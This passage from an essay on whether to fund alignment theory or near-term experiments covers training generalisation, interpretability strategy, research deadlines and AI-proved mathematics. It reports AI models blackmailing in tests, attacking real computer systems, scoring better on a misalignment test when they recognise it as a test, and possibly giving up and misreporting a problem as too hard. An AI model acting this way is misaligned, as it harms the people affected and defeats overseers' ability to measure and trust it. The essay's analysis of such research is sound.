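| None | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the test, good behaviour only | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Scenarios like the test, with ethical reasons | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The advice contained 1/28 as much text as the largest set of scenarios resembling the test, but the model trained on the advice did better on a separate, broader audit. Training on scenarios like the test could also make the test results misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in very different situations. Nobody derived these findings from a theorem, and they would have been hard to discover without a model to train.

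Seven months later Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the earlier result, because some training carries over to new situations and much of it doesn't. Experimenters mostly find out which by trying. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models with identical alignment fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on which documents they had trained on beforehand. Examples of good behaviour therefore don't determine what a model learns from them. A theory that predicted what a model would learn would be very valuable, and the experiments have given theorists a definite effect to predict.

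Two leading teams in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, have moved towards experiments with nearer-term uses. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced a shift from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on which they could measure progress. Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic, from seeking a full understanding of models to work that should help immediately or within 6 to 18 months. These teams had tried the ambitious approach for years, so their choice deserves some weight. But one of Lindsey's reasons, the need to investigate recent incidents in which Claude attacked real computer systems, would apply even if the long-term research were going well.

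Experimenters need a way to notice when a measurable task no longer reflects the goal they care about. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review of the Google DeepMind proposal, calls the lack of one the proposal's central gap. In the review's example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0 per cent on a test of misalignment, but 8 per cent when researchers suppressed its internal signal for recognising a test. It is encouraging that another experiment exposed the problem, but somebody first had to suspect that the score of 0 was wrong, and nobody knows whether 8 per cent is right either.

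### Deadlines

Time may be the biggest difference. The older theories took roughly two to four decades to produce their best-known working artifacts, and for most of that time a delay would have done no terrible harm. In late 2026, forecasts of when AI would outperform human experts at research ranged from a few years to well over a decade. Simon and colleagues hope for answers to their ten main open problems within ten years, but note that major sciences have usually needed several decades.

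It would be a mistake to conclude that slow research is pointless. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the deadline is equally likely to be three years away or fifteen. Of the programmes that would eventually succeed, 5 per cent do so within three years and 30 per cent within fifteen. A programme with a 17 per cent chance of ever succeeding then has a chance of succeeding in time of

0.17 × (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.30)

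or about 3 per cent. Six-sevenths of that comes from the case in which the deadline is fifteen years away. A funder who pays for slow theory is therefore betting mostly on having more time. They don't need to believe that powerful AI is a long way off, only that it might be.

Work with a horizon of 6 to 18 months is a better choice than theory if the deadline is close. If the deadline is fifteen years away, many of today's experiments will concern models that nobody uses any more. Theory may last longer, though MIRI's experience shows that it too can become less relevant when the technology changes. A funder who is unsure about the deadline has a good reason to pay for both.

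### What AI mathematics changes

AI mathematics may make the older timetables a poor guide. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel 2026) reports that the announcement was four pages long and the formal proof was 17 million lines of Lean. The hypothesis was one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million each in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one of them by the start of 2026.

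Systems that can prove the Riemann hypothesis can presumably prove many of the smaller results that alignment theories need. They can also save researchers from wasted effort, as an OpenAI model did when it refuted ARC's conjecture, though a refutation a few months earlier would have saved more. A theorist who once needed a year to discover that a definition had absurd consequences may soon need only a week, and could try many more definitions.

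AI systems' ability to prove theorems also makes a hard theorem weaker evidence of a programme's depth. When proving one took very good mathematicians years of work, a theorem showed that talented people had taken the programme seriously and found enough structure in it to make progress. If successful programmes were four times as likely as failures to produce such a theorem, producing one would raise a programme's chance of success from 5 per cent to about 17 per cent. If AI systems helped 90 per cent of successful programmes and 60 per cent of failures to produce one, the chance would rise only to about 7 per cent.

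A theorem's content matters as much as it did before AI models could prove theorems. Engineers would find Shannon's limit just as useful if an AI model had proved it. The difficulty of a proof was never a reliable sign of the theorem's usefulness. Shannon's argument for the simplest noisy channel is mostly counting, while Thom's much harder theorem did little for social science.

Some mathematicians want their field to value work other than proving difficult theorems. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) calls one of his best theorems "shockingly easy to prove", because most of the work was in getting the preliminaries right. In *Evaluating mathematical merit*, Guo (2026) proposes subtracting from a mathematician's credit whatever standard AI tools could have reproduced, even if the mathematician did it by hand. This leaves mainly the choice of problem, the decisive observations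 and the new concepts. Guo's rule is for judging people, and a funder should still care about a useful result whoever or whatever produced it. But the contributions Guo would still credit include most of what made Diffie and Merkle's early work valuable, when neither had a difficult theorem to show.

### Why definitions may stay slow

Making proofs easier to produce will help least where nobody knows what to prove. *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) separates conceptual alignment research from empirical research, in which people run experiments with some notion of alignment already in mind. Conceptual researchers try to improve that notion, which includes deciding what to measure. The third type is the engineering work of making a particular system more aligned. Cotton-Barratt expects conceptual research to be harder to automate than empirical research because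 it has no reliable signal of progress.

A study from Anthropic's fellows programme fits this prediction. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten kinds of failure to fix, including deception and flattery. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained a model for about half an hour and used the model's scores on safety benchmarks to improve the method. The agents' best results beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Giving the agents human ideas to start from didn't improve their results.

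Researchers could already measure all ten failures. Nobody has a comparable benchmark for whether a definition of honesty is the right one. Cotton-Barratt suggests building benchmarks for conceptual research and training models on examples of it. He thinks that anyone who automated it well would have come close to solving alignment. But if people can't yet recognise a good definition of alignment, they will have trouble telling whether an AI system has found one or only written something that sounds convincing.

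Simon and colleagues consider the objection that human theorists are unnecessary because AI will understand itself before people do. They reply that theory is already useful, that for some time breakthroughs will probably come from experts working with AI, and that people who want to oversee AI systems need a theory they can understand themselves. The third reply is the strongest for alignment. The second is a forecast that seemed more likely to be right when they made it in April 2026 than it did by the end of November.

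### The same ability brings the deadline closer

If AI models can make leaps like the Riemann proof in mathematics, they may soon make similar leaps in AI research, which would leave less time to solve alignment. *Riemann is Good News For Alignment* (Snider, 2026) reports that the mathematician Timothy Gowers and MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky were among those who saw the proof as a bad sign. Yudkowsky had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a dangerous threshold.

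Snider agrees that time is short but disagrees that the news is bad. Claude reached superhuman ability in mathematics before it could act independently across most of the real world, and it worked on the proof without any reported incident. This is evidence against the common objection that any AI system able to do alignment research would be too dangerous to trust with it. Snider hopes that a model could apply the same persistence to understanding how neural networks work internally.

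The proof is weaker evidence for this hope than it might seem, because Alpöge could check Claude's reasoning with Lean and did not have to trust it. Snider does point out that Claude could have given up and reported that the problem was too hard, which Lean could not have detected and Alpöge probably wouldn't have noticed. Even so, this was one project, in a subject where success is unusually easy to recognise.

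A commenter on Snider's article doubted that any lasting form of alignment exists. If the commenter is right, the proof brings the danger closer without helping alignment research. If a lasting form does exist, the proof is more encouraging for researchers who have a precise question than for those still looking for one. For example, ARC can already ask an AI system to beat sampling on a particular network, but can't yet ask it to prove that a model is honest.

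### Elegance traps

When proofs are easy to produce, it is also easier for a programme to continue after it has run out of ideas. *Is theory good or bad for AI safety?*, an essay by a member of the research organisation PIBBSS, warns of "elegance traps", in which researchers get promising early results, then keep extending their one big programme to greater depth or generality long after it has stopped producing new ideas or applications. People in the field may still convince themselves that the work is useful, or credit it with applications that don't really depend on it.

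Even in information theory, researchers spent years stuck on maximising the minimum distance between codewords, but they could measure how far their codes still were from channel capacity. Most alignment theories have no such measure, so their supporters could stay stuck for longer without anyone being able to prove it.

The essay also gives the other side, citing Georg Cantor, Paul Dirac, Dan Shechtman and Andrew Wiles, who all pursued ideas that they found elegant and that other people took a long time to understand or apply. But these are famous successes, and Shechtman is an odd choice because his main discovery was a pattern he saw through an electron microscope. The essay answers, more usefully, that such people might have succeeded sooner if they had put more effort into testing and explaining their ideas.

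Funders find elegance traps hard to spot. According to the essay, they distribute millions of dollars on the basis of slogans for or against theory, and some empty projects win money with fashionable keywords because no funder knows enough to recognise that they are empty. A steady flow of new theorems used to give some reassurance that a programme was still making progress. An AI system can now produce new theorems for as long as somebody pays for it, so a funder would learn more by asking whether anyone outside the programme has started using its ideas.
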